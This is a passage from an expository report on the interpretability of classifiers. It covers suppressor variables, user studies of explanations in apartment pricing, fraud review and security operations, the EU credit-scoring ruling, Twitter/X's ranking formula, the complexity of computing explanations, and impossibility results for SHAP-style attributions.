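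The algebra in Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues' two-feature study shows why these methods fail. For a linear classifier whose features average 0, the common version of SHAP, another popular method, credits each feature with its weight times its value. In the heartbeat example with s = 1 and d = 3, the first electrode gets 4 and the second, the suppressor, gets −3. A *counterfactual explanation*, the smallest change that would reverse the classification, also involves the suppressor, because it would move both readings to 3.5. The methods that gave the suppressor no credit all used correlations in the data, but using correlations is not sufficient, since a version of SHAP that takes them into account still credited the suppressor.

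*EXACT* (2024), which describes a platform for such tests, reports the same weakness on images where smoothed background noise turns some pixels into suppressors.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) tried to extend the correction beyond linear classifiers in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Their method, PatternLocal, starts from a linear approximation of the classifier near one input, such as LIME provides. It then uses training examples near that input to measure how each feature varies with the approximation's output. In a small test, the category depended on whether two hidden signals had the same sign, and a third feature contained only noise. LIME and SHAP assigned substantial importance to the noise feature, while PatternLocal assigned it almost none.

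On larger images, PatternLocal generally did better than the other explanation methods. In the hardest setting, where shapes moved and rotated against correlated noise, it was no better than simple edge detectors and sometimes worse. Edge detectors don't use the classifier at all, so an explanation method should be able to beat them. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned every method's settings against the known correct answers, which made the comparison fair, but someone with a real classifier doesn't have those answers. PatternLocal also needs representative training data near each case, which people using somebody else's classifier may not have.

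*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method for applying the correction to classifiers that add up a separate curve for each feature. These classifiers can give weight to suppressors just as linear ones do, despite their reputation for being readable.

### What a weight does state

A defender of the criticised methods can reply that they were marked down for explaining what the classifier uses rather than what is being detected. The classifiers in these tests did use the upper right corner, so an explanation that left it out would have misdescribed them. I think this reply is correct, and it also applies to weights. A weight of −1 on x₂ means that if x₂ goes up by 1 and nothing else changes, the score goes down by 1. This is true for every input, whatever the training data.

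Predicting the effect of the loose electrode requires the original weights. The electrode's reading fell by 3 and the score rose by 3, as its weight implies. The corrected weight of 0 would not have predicted this, and a technician who took it to mean that the second electrode was unnecessary and unplugged it would have caused the failure. A surgeon who wants to know which tissue produces the signal needs the corrected weights instead.

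A weight gives the change in the score when one recorded number changes and nothing else does. If the heart beats more strongly, however, both readings rise by the same amount and the score stays the same. The weight alone therefore doesn't show how the score responds when the thing being measured changes, which can differ from the effect of changing the recorded number. In this example, the formula contains x₂, but the score is statistically independent of it. Haufe and colleagues (2026) point out that in such cases it becomes unclear what it means for a classifier to "use" a feature.

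This ambiguity matters in practice when the feature is sensitive. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good classifier may give age a weight to adjust for it, and a doctor who sees the weight could wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor. They raise the same problem for hiring, where a weight on sex might mean that the classifier uses sex as evidence about performance, or that it corrects the other features for a difference between men and women that is unrelated to performance. In the second case, deleting sex from the features would make the scores depend on it more. The weight alone doesn't show which case applies, so an auditor would have to compare the scores of men and women who perform equally well.

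## Do people understand a classifier better when they are shown its formula?

Haufe and colleagues' argument is about what a careful reader with access to the data could infer from a list of weights. Several research groups have tested what people do when they see a formula, or an explanation given in place of one. The benefits were mostly smaller than the researchers had expected.

### Apartment prices with and without the weights

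Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, whom they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They pre-registered the experiments, meaning that they put their hypotheses on record before collecting the data. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, and most of them had the help of this model:

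price = $350,000 × number of bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predicted price. Some had the two-feature model above, and others had a version that kept the same two weights and constant but added six features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Apart from one deliberately odd case, both models gave the same price for every apartment after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Everyone also saw all eight facts about each apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

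In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the real price of each, and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, four groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. A fifth group estimated the prices without a model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were much better at guessing its output. The test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than the other groups', a large effect. The experiment measured Lipton's simulatability in ordinary people instead of assuming it. But when the model had eight features, people who saw the weights made the largest errors of any group, slightly larger than those of people who used the same model with its weights hidden. The researchers noticed this only after the fact, so it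 is weaker evidence than a result they had predicted, but the second experiment had the same pattern. Eight weights are very few compared with the 1,899 in Burrell's spam filter.

Being able to guess the model's output did not make people follow it more. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the model's two weights gave estimates no closer to the model's prices than people whose model had eight hidden weights. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a $50,000 difference. Following the model more closely would have made participants' estimates more accurate, because those who had the model did better than those without it but worse than the model itself.

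### One bedroom, three bathrooms

The last two apartments in the test had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model uses the number of bathrooms without comparing it with the number of bedrooms, so it predicts a very high price for such apartments. The table shows three unusual apartments from the experiments and an ordinary one.

| Apartment | Model's calculation | Model's price | Sold for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
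| 1 bedroom, 1 bathroom, 788 sq ft | 350,000 + 788,000 − 260,000 | $878,000 | $1,170,000 |
| 1 bedroom, 2 bathrooms, 750 sq ft | 700,000 + 750,000 − 260,000 | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 | $1,516,000 | invented |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | 1,050,000 + 350,000 − 260,000 | $1,140,000 | invented |

In the first experiment, people who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting its inflated price for the 726-square-foot apartment than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed the cause, "$350,000 per bathroom". The published tables imply that their estimates stayed about $37,000 closer to the model's price, or about 0.2 of a standard deviation. This effect is small, and much smaller than the gain in guessing the model's output. It was somewhat larger, at about 0.3, in a repeat with 750 new participants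 and all prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country. For the apartment with two bathrooms, neither experiment found a significant difference in how far people departed from the model.

Unlike in the earlier experiments, showing people the weights did no harm in the third. Its 1,000 participants priced all twelve apartments before they had heard of any model, and revised their estimates afterwards. The researchers suggested that pricing the apartments first had forced people to look at them, whereas in the earlier experiments a screen full of numbers had distracted participants from doing so.

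The researchers tested this idea on 800 more people, using only the two-feature model. Showing the weights again made people worse at correcting the model's prices for both three-bathroom apartments. When participants saw a warning in red that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, showing the weights no longer made a significant difference. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the warning also showed people exactly what to look for. A real system would need a way to detect unusual inputs. The researchers propose using a second model for this, and also suggest hiding the weights until a user asks for them.

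In these experiments, the formula helped the researchers find the model's mistakes, although it was slightly harmful to people trying to price one apartment after another. The researchers noticed the $350,000 in the formula and worked out what an extra bathroom would do if everything else stayed the same, which led them to apartments that would mislead the model. They say this would have been harder with a black box.

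### From prices to verdicts

The apartment models predicted quantities, not classes, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues leave classification to future work. A linear classifier's score is the same kind of sum, so the finding about guessing the output probably applies to classifiers too. Guessing a verdict may even be easier than guessing a price. The message in the worked example at the start of this report scored 1.7 against a threshold of 0, so a reader could misjudge the score by a full point and still get the verdict right. When the score is close to the threshold, a small mistake in the sum can lead to the wrong verdict.

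It is harder to predict how well people would catch a classifier's mistakes. A price of $1.5 million for a one-bedroom apartment looks odd, and a participant who doubts it can move partway towards a lower figure. The verdict "spam" includes no amount that could look odd, and a reader can only accept or overturn it. That could make mistakes easier to miss, or it could make people look at the message itself more carefully.

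There is a little direct evidence. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study in which non-professionals used a classifier and an explanation to decide whether something was malicious. They often agreed with the classifier whatever the explanation contained, and the number of features shown did not significantly affect whether they agreed. Similarly, in the apartment study, showing people the weights did not change how closely they followed good predictions.

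### Fraud analysts with real, random and irrelevant explanations

Crowd workers pricing apartments have little experience of the task and little at stake. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a study with three professional fraud analysts and real orders from a large online shop. The shop's classifier gives each order a score from 0 to 1,000. It approves orders below 500, rejects those above 617, and leaves most of the rest to analysts, who can approve an order, reject it, or pass it to a senior colleague.

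The classifier is a *random forest*, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Its full specification is too long to read in a working day, so the study tested feature attributions instead. Next to the score, analysts saw the six features that contributed most to it, in red if they pushed towards fraud and in green if they pushed away from it. LIME, TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for decision trees) produced these lists. The researchers also included two placebos, one listing random features and the other listing useless ones, such as the seconds in the time of the order. Analysts judged 500 orders under each condition.

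| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Time per decision | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| order details only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% |
| details and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% |
| with TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% |
| with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% |
| with LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% |
| with random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% |
| with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% |

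The score alone made the analysts faster, mostly because they passed fewer orders to a senior colleague, and each order passed on added ten minutes to the recorded time. Adding an explanation slowed them down again, significantly for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. It did not significantly improve their decisions on any measure, and the real explanations did no better than the placebos.

Explanations did affect how the analysts felt. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. They could also tell good explanations from bad ones, since they gave the information they had lower ratings when the lists were random or irrelevant. But none of this changed how often they asked a senior colleague for help. In the first apartment experiment, too, people reported more confidence in the model with two visible weights than in the one with eight hidden ones,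 but departed from both models' predictions by the same amount. A company that asks its staff whether explanations help may therefore learn very little about whether the explanations improve their decisions.

There were only three analysts, and they worked through the conditions in sequence, with the explanations last. Practice could account for some of the speed they gained when the score was added. It can't easily account for the slowdown afterwards, because more practice should have made them faster. The lack of a significant improvement doesn't rule out a small one.

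Amarasinghe and colleagues' main argument is about how to test explanations. An earlier study by Jesus and colleagues, with the same analysts and the same shop, concluded that explanations improved accuracy. But half of the orders in that study were fraudulent, compared with 15% of the orders the analysts normally review. The analysts also couldn't pass an order on to someone else, and the study counted every mistake equally. When Amarasinghe and colleagues corrected these problems, the benefit disappeared.

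Because 15% of the orders were fraudulent, an analyst who approved every order would be right about 85% of the time, which is higher than any accuracy in the table. The researchers therefore counted the money lost. They assumed that approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value and that blocking a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its value, partly because some customers won't come back. The LIME condition had both the highest accuracy and the largest loss of revenue, although the difference in revenue could be due to chance.

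They also doubt that guessing a model's output is a good test of an explanation, because hardly anyone has to do this at work and because success at it did not predict success at a real task in a study by Buçinca and colleagues. If they are right, few users need the clearest benefit that visible weights gave in the apartment experiments.

Few studies in security test explanations on users. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed more than 300 papers on explainable machine learning for security and classified 75 of them. Of these, 58% proposed explanations to help the people who use a classifier, but only 14% included a study with users.

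### A tool that analysts seldom opened

The report by Nyre-Yu and colleagues, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, provides better evidence that a deployed explanation tool saw little use than that it did not make analysts more accurate. Researchers who cite the report usually make both claims.

Eleven security analysts at a large organisation took turns deciding whether automated alerts about files were real threats. A classifier labelled each file as malicious, benign or uncertain, and a new tool used TreeSHAP to list the ten features that most influenced the label. The researchers recorded clicks and other activity in the analysts' software for 36 days before installing the tool and 43 days afterwards. The classifier raised 2,834 alerts, but analysts promoted only 17 of them to "events" for further investigation, and the researchers analysed those 17. Analysts opened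 an older explanation display in two of the nine events before the change, and the new one in two of the eight events afterwards.

The claim about accuracy therefore rests on four events in which an analyst looked at an explanation. Moreover, the researchers compared analysts' agreement with the classifier, not their accuracy. Analysts agreed with it in three of the four events, and in the fourth the classifier had answered "uncertain". Analysts disagreed with the classifier in only one of all 17 events, so better explanations had almost no chance to change anyone's mind. The study is good evidence that these analysts did not seek out explanations, but it can't show how explanations would have affected analysts who used them.

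Analysts neglected the tool partly because it was in a different program from the one where they recorded their conclusions, inside a menu that they had to expand, and some had missed the training session. More fundamentally, their job was to find out whether a file was dangerous. They had the file itself and several detection systems, which often contradicted each other. Working out why one system had classified the file as it did was seldom the quickest way to an answer. *Survey Perspective* (2025), a study of explainable AI among security analysts, reports that conflicting alerts are a common complaint.

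Nyre-Yu and colleagues then interviewed three people who maintained the classifier. The maintainers look for wrong verdicts, determine the correct ones, and retrain the classifier every week or month. They had more reason than the analysts to ask why it had judged a file as it did, but they wanted different information, including a measure of the classifier's certainty, which was missing. They also pointed out that ten features account for only a small part of the total, and suggested showing two sums, one for everything that pointed to "malicious" and one for everything that pointed to "benign". The ten largest word weights listed for Burrell's spam filter likewise accounted for only a small part of the total.

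Analysts do adopt some new tools. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how two doctoral researchers spent six months in a company's security team. They did the same work as the analysts and built language-model assistants for tasks the analysts found tedious, such as writing database queries. The team was sceptical at first but came to use the assistants regularly. The study had no comparison group, and it tested a way of developing tools rather than explanations. Still, it suggests that the poor fit with the analysts' work was an important part of what went wrong at Sandia.

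### Which kind of explanation?

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation and found more encouraging results. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four for each style, with an AI system's recommendation. One style showed only how confident the system was. Another gave the system's reasons in two or three sentences. The counterfactual style showed what would have changed the recommendation, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats, and sometimes let participants try out changes with a slider. The hybrid style showed the confidence first and the reasons on request.

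| Style | Accuracy | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| confidence | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| written reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

Participants were significantly more accurate with the counterfactual and hybrid styles than with the other two, but the difference between counterfactual and hybrid could be due to chance. Participants found the counterfactuals the most demanding. They read the written reasons quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them too readily.

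These results conflict less with the study of fraud analysts than they seem to. Rajhans did not test recommendations without explanations, so the study can't show that any style of explanation is better than the recommendation alone. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the recommendations were right, so it is unclear whether participants caught more mistakes or just followed more good advice. A language model wrote the reasons from a template, not from a classifier's weights. Each style's accuracy is based on 96 judgements, and Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the resulting guidelines preliminary. The study gives some reason to prefer "what would have changed the result" to a bare number, if the user has time for it.

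### What a refused customer can demand

Unlike an analyst, the customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case had a single decision to deal with, which was about himself, and he wanted to know whether to dispute it. An Austrian court had already found, in a final ruling, that the firm had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and the firm had neither provided it nor adequately explained why it couldn't. When the customer asked another court to enforce the ruling, the judges did not know what the firm had to do, so they referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

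The Court reasoned that the purpose of the right is to let a person understand an automated decision and challenge it. Datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the requirement that the firm explain the principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, so a general account of how credit scoring works is not enough. Neither the bare algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is acceptable.

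This went further than earlier European guidelines, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. The guidelines said only that a firm did not have to disclose its full algorithm if it could find a simpler way to explain the decision. The Court also ruled out national laws that deny access as a general rule whenever trade secrets are at stake.

The Court wrote that it "could" be appropriate to tell people how the result would have changed with different data. People sometimes summarise the judgment as a right to be told this, but a firm may be able to meet the standard in another way.

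An invented credit classifier illustrates why the suggestion is useful. It accepts a customer if this score is above 0:

score = 0.5 × years at current address − 1.5 × missed payments + 0.5

An applicant who has lived at the same address for one year and has one missed payment on record scores 0.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the firm refuses her. The firm could send her the formula, or it could write that she would have been accepted without the missed payment, or if she had lived at her address for three years. Both statements follow from the formula, but if the firm writes them out, she doesn't have to work them out herself. If she has never missed a payment, she also knows which record to dispute.

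The letter is less useful if her data are correct and she thinks the rule is unfair. It doesn't show whether people who have moved recently are less likely to pay, or whether the classifier uses the address as a suppressor variable, to correct for something else. To challenge the rule, she would need evidence about other customers, which neither the letter nor the formula contains.

The experiments offer only indirect support for the Court's approach. Rajhans's participants did well with counterfactuals but found them tiring, and the Court wants explanations to be concise. The apartment experiments suggest that people who are shown a formula may miss something odd about the case they are judging. But the participants were judging strangers' apartments, whereas a refused customer knows her own payment history and has a strong reason to check it. Researchers could test this better by giving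 real applicants letters based on records with deliberate errors and counting how many errors they find.

### Twitter's weights and X's code

A company can also publish its formula to everyone. Twitter did this in March 2023, when it released much of the code that chose posts for its users' feeds. The system ranked posts rather than sorting them into categories, but its last step was a weighted sum like a linear classifier's score:

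score of a post = sum of (weight of each action × predicted probability that the user takes it)

| Action by the user | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| likes the post | 0.5 |
| reposts it | 1 |
| replies to it | 13.5 |
| replies, and the author responds | 75 |
| asks to see less of it, or blocks or mutes the author | −74 |
| reports it | −369 |

Twitter's formula gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, so the same increase in probability raised a post's score 27 times as much for a reply. But users like posts far more often than they reply to them. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.2% chance of replying, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the reply adds 0.027. According to Twitter's documentation, engineers originally chose the weights so that each action would contribute about equally on average, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's own measures of success. Much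 of the difference between the weights therefore reflects how rare each action is.

Researchers could learn from the release which reactions Twitter counted and whether each one raised or lowered a post's score. They could not work out how a particular post would rank, because the probabilities of those reactions came from a neural network with about 48 million weights. Twitter kept those weights and the training data private, citing its users' safety and privacy. For example, researchers could see that a likely reply raised a post's score, but they could not tell which posts the network would rate as likely to get replies.

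Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, argued that publishing the code would be embarrassing at first but would lead to rapid improvements and earn people's trust. He also admitted that nobody at the company fully understood the algorithm. The apartment experiments give his argument some support, because the researchers found the model's weakness by reading its formula. Outside programmers looking for faults in Twitter's code were in a similar position, but they could read only part of the system.

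In January 2026 the company, by then called X, released the code of a new system, which still adds up weighted probabilities of likes, replies, blocks and other actions. A neural network based on Grok, the language model of X's sister company xAI, now predicts those probabilities from the user's past actions, and X's engineers wrote that they had removed every hand-designed feature. Musk, who called the system poor, promised to publish updates every four weeks with notes on what had changed, so that the public could watch the company improve it. Regular releases would let researchers follow changes in the design. This time, however, X withheld the values of the weights, so a reader of the code can see that a predicted block lowers a post's score, but not how many predicted replies would make up for it. Publishing the values could also help people who want to manipulate the feed.

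## Can software work out from the weights what a person cannot?

A computer can add up 1,899 weights in less than a millisecond, so software can easily do the sums that gave people trouble in the apartment experiments. But it cannot check every possible input. Burrell's filter has 1,899 yes-or-no features, which allow 2^1,899 different inputs, or more than 10^571, and no computer can run the filter on all of them. To answer a question about all of them, a program needs a method that avoids checking each one, and whether such a method exists depends on the question and the kind of classifier.

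In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) sorted several such questions by the computing time they require. They considered only classifiers with yes-or-no features. They call a question easy if some algorithm answers it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the classifier's size. Doubling the number of features might make the work take four or eight times as long. Trying every input, by contrast, takes twice as long with each added feature.

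### Three questions about four words

Take a small filter whose features are four words:

score = 5 × "click" + 4 × "dollar" + 3 × "visit" − 6 × "meeting" − 4

A message that contains the first three words but not "meeting" scores 8, which is above the threshold of 0, so the filter flags it as spam.

A program can use the weights to find the fewest words to add or delete to reverse the verdict. Adding "meeting" lowers the score by 6, deleting "click" lowers it by 5, deleting "dollar" by 4 and deleting "visit" by 3. Adding "meeting" alone leaves a score of 2, so one change is not enough. Deleting "click" as well brings the score to −3, which reverses the verdict. The program doesn't have to try out combinations, because no other pair of changes could lower the score further. With 1,899 words, it would sort the possible changes once by how much they lower the score and work down the list.

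Software can just as easily find the smallest set of facts that guarantees the verdict, which Barceló and colleagues call a minimum *sufficient reason*. Here, the presence of "click" and the absence of "meeting" are enough, because the score is then at least 1 whether or not the other two words appear.

Now suppose we know only that a message contains "click", and want to know how many of the possible messages the filter would flag.

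| Other words in the message | Score | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | yes |
| "dollar" | 5 | yes |
| "visit" | 4 | yes |
| "dollar", "visit" | 8 | yes |
| "meeting" | −5 | no |
| "meeting", "dollar" | −1 | no |
| "meeting", "visit" | −2 | no |
| "meeting", "dollar", "visit" | 2 | yes |

The filter flags five of the eight. Sorting the words by weight doesn't give this number, and each additional unknown word doubles the table's length. Barceló and colleagues prove that this counting problem is *#P-complete* (pronounced "sharp P complete") for linear classifiers, which puts it among the hardest in a large class of counting problems. They show that a fast method for it would also solve the knapsack counting problem, which involves counting the ways to choose items without exceeding a weight limit. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any #P-complete problem, and most researchers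 believe none exists.

So even a linear classifier, with every weight in plain view, has an aspect that software cannot always compute exactly in a reasonable time.

### Estimates, and what they estimate

This result is less serious for an actual spam filter than it sounds. A program can go through the words one at a time and tally how many combinations reach each total. Combinations with the same total share an entry, so the tally stays short if the weights are small whole numbers. If each of 1,899 weights were a whole number between −100 and 100, there could be at most 379,801 different totals, and an ordinary computer could finish the count in minutes. An engineer can get such weights by rounding, though this changes a few classifications. Barceló and colleagues also show that, for any linear classifier, an efficient algorithm can estimate the count to within any chosen percentage.

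Sampling is simpler still, and works for any classifier. If a program fills in the unknown features at random 10,000 times, the share of samples flagged will be within about one percentage point of the true share 19 times out of 20, however many features there are. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but not for finding rare exceptions. If a classifier flags one combination in a billion, 10,000 samples will almost certainly include no flagged combinations, so the result will be the same as for a classifier that flags nothing.

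A worse problem is that the count treats every combination as equally likely. If each word has an even chance of occurring, a random message contains about 950 of the 1,899 vocabulary words, whereas the sample e-mail in the exercise handout contains 45. An exact count for Burrell's filter would therefore describe messages that nobody sends. In the small example, the filter flags 62.5% of the combinations. If "meeting" occurred in 90% of messages and the other two unknown words each occurred in half, it would flag only 32.5% of messages. One can instead sample real mail, and the estimate then describes that mail.

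### Neural networks are harder, mostly

A neural network can be built to compute any logical formula by combining enough simple units. In the networks that Barceló and colleagues study, a unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit with three inputs of 0 or 1, weights of 1 and a constant of −2 outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1. A unit with one such input, a weight of −1 and a constant of 1 turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Because networks of these units can compute any formula, a program that could quickly answer every question about networks could also solve the hard problems of logic quickly.

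| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the smallest change that reverses the verdict? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Do these facts guarantee the verdict? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that does? | NP-complete | easy | harder still |
| How many completions does it flag? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

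For an *NP-complete* problem, a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a polynomial-time way to find one. For a *coNP-complete* problem, a program can quickly check a proposed counterexample.

The table supports the common belief, which Lipton had questioned, that linear classifiers are easier to understand than networks. Counting looks like an exception, but a program can approximate the count efficiently for a linear classifier and, under standard assumptions, cannot do so for a network. Neither trees nor linear classifiers are easier overall. A program can count a tree's verdicts branch by branch, but finding the shortest reason for one of them may be hard.

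These results describe the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to analyze. A program can test every single-word change to a message by running the network 1,899 times, and every pair of changes with about 1.8 million runs, but testing every set of three takes 1.1 billion. So software can find out whether changing one or two words would reverse the network's classification, but may be unable to rule out that changing some combination of ten would. Barceló and colleagues also show that, under a plausible but unproven assumption about computational complexity, finding the smallest change that reverses the classification is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of six.

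Researchers who study how long explanations take to compute don't claim that computing time is the right measure of whether people can understand a classifier. With a linear classifier, for example, a program can instantly find the smallest change to a message that would change its classification, but the user learns only one fact about one message. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) applies the same analysis of computing time to questions about a model as a whole.

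### Dividing a score among the features

Most explanation software computes feature attributions, like those the fraud analysts saw, and isn't built to answer these questions. Two of the best-known attribution methods are Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

Integrated Gradients compares the input x with a *baseline* x′, such as an input in which every feature is 0. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and keeps track of how steeply the score responds to each feature on the way:

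attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average slope of the score with respect to feature i along the line

To compute the slopes, the software needs the network's weights.

SHAP requires only the ability to run the classifier. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in the expected output, and averages this credit over all possible orders. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a message contains both "click" and "dollar", and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that each word independently occurs in half of all messages. For a message with both words, the calculation is as follows.

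| Order | Credit for "click" | Credit for "dollar" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "click" first | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| "dollar" first | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| **average** | **0.375** | **0.375** |

The two credits add up to 0.75, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 0.25.

This example avoids a difficulty because its words are independent. To find the expected output when only some features are known, the software has to fill in the rest. *Interventional* SHAP takes the missing values from other files, whether or not they fit the known ones, while *conditional* SHAP takes them only from files that share the known values. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) argue in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that both go wrong for detectors that read the structure of Windows programs, because features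 such as a program's headers, text strings and byte statistics depend on one another.

The interventional version may combine the headers of one program with the byte statistics of another and run the detector on a file that could not exist. This is harmless for a linear classifier, because a feature adds the same amount to the score regardless of the other features. A detector made of decision trees or a neural network may produce any output on such a file, because its training data contained none like it.

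The conditional version avoids impossible files, but it can credit features that the detector never reads. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if a file's bytes look random and 0 otherwise, and half of all files look random. It ignores a second feature, R, but 90% of the files with R look random. By Mohseni and colleagues' formula, R gets

½ × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2

In another collection, where only 30% of the files with R look random, R gets ½ × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.1. The detector and the file are the same, but R, which the detector doesn't use, now counts as evidence against malware instead of for it. Duplicate features also take credit from the feature the detector uses. If four features reveal the same fact and the detector uses one of them, each gets a quarter of the credit. Mohseni and colleagues added redundant features to EMBER-2018, a public data set of Windows programs, while keeping two detectors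 fixed. Credit moved away from the features the detectors used, closely following the formula, while their accuracy stayed the same.

Conditional SHAP can be defended as a measure of what a feature reveals about the output, and R does reveal something about it. An analyst may legitimately want to know this, as with suppressor variables. But conditional SHAP would mislead an analyst who wants to know which features the detector uses.

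### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

An attribution can mislead even when there is just one feature, so dependence between features is not the only problem. Suppose two classifiers both score 0 at the baseline, where the feature is 0, and 1 at the input, where the feature is 1. Between those points, the first classifier's score rises in a straight line, while the second's rises to 2 when the feature is 0.5 and then falls back to 1.

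| | First classifier | Second classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| slope from 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| slope from 0.5 to 1 | 1 | −2 |
| average slope, and so the attribution | 1 | 1 |
| slope at the input | 1 | −2 |
| score if the feature rises to 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The last row assumes that the lines continue. With a threshold of 0.9, both classifiers flag the original input, and both attributions are 1. After a small increase in the feature, the first classifier still flags the input but the second does not. SHAP with the same baseline also gives 1 in both cases, because it assigns all the credit to the only feature.

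*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that every attribution method that is complete and linear has this weakness, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the score for the input and the average score for the baseline. It is *linear* if, when the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

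Imagine a user who sees only the attributions and has to say whether raising a feature would raise the score or lower it. Let p be the chance that the user is right when it would rise, and q the chance that the user is right when it would fall, each for the least favourable classifier. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so by this measure the attributions can't be relied on to do better than a coin toss. The same is true when the question is whether the score responds to the feature at all.

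The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature can take a range of values around the input, and part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the family of possible classifiers includes ones that behave in any given way inside that neighbourhood and continue outside it in straight pieces with different slopes. The second classifier in the example bends at 0.5, away from the input, which gives it the same total as the first. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear classifiers don't, because a straight line can't bend. For linear classifiers, the attributions do show how the score responds.

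Training may seldom produce the least favourable network, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They took 20 test examples, changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction, ran the networks on the altered copies, and checked whether the attributions had predicted the outcome. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the neighbourhood of the input, including LIME and the plain slope, did much better on some of the tables. On images, no method did noticeably better than guessing.

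This directly tested whether a summary of a network predicts its behaviour on new inputs, though only on inputs very close to old ones. The poor results for images are more worrying than the theorem because ordinary training produced those networks.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the classifier repeatedly to answer it. Suppose the output can't change faster than a given feature does, and the user wants to know whether changing that feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five runs at random values give a 92% chance of detecting such an effect. For ten features together, a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is reliable for a narrow question but, like counting, soon becomes impractical as features are added.

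### Comparing explanations of malware detectors

Explanation methods nevertheless did reasonably well in an earlier comparison. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) tested six of them on four neural networks: two that detect Android malware, one that detects malicious PDF files, and one that detects vulnerable code. The researchers removed the features that each method ranked highest and measured how much of the classifier's score remained, which should drop quickly if those features matter. The researchers also ran each method several times on the same inputs and compared the top features.

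| Method | Uses the weights | Score remaining (lower is better) | Overlap between runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | 0.431 | 100% |
| LRP | yes | 0.454 | 100% |
| LIME | no | 0.582 | 35% |
| plain slope | yes | 0.600 | 100% |
| LEMNA | no | 0.702 | 29% |
| SHAP | no | 0.823 | 28% |

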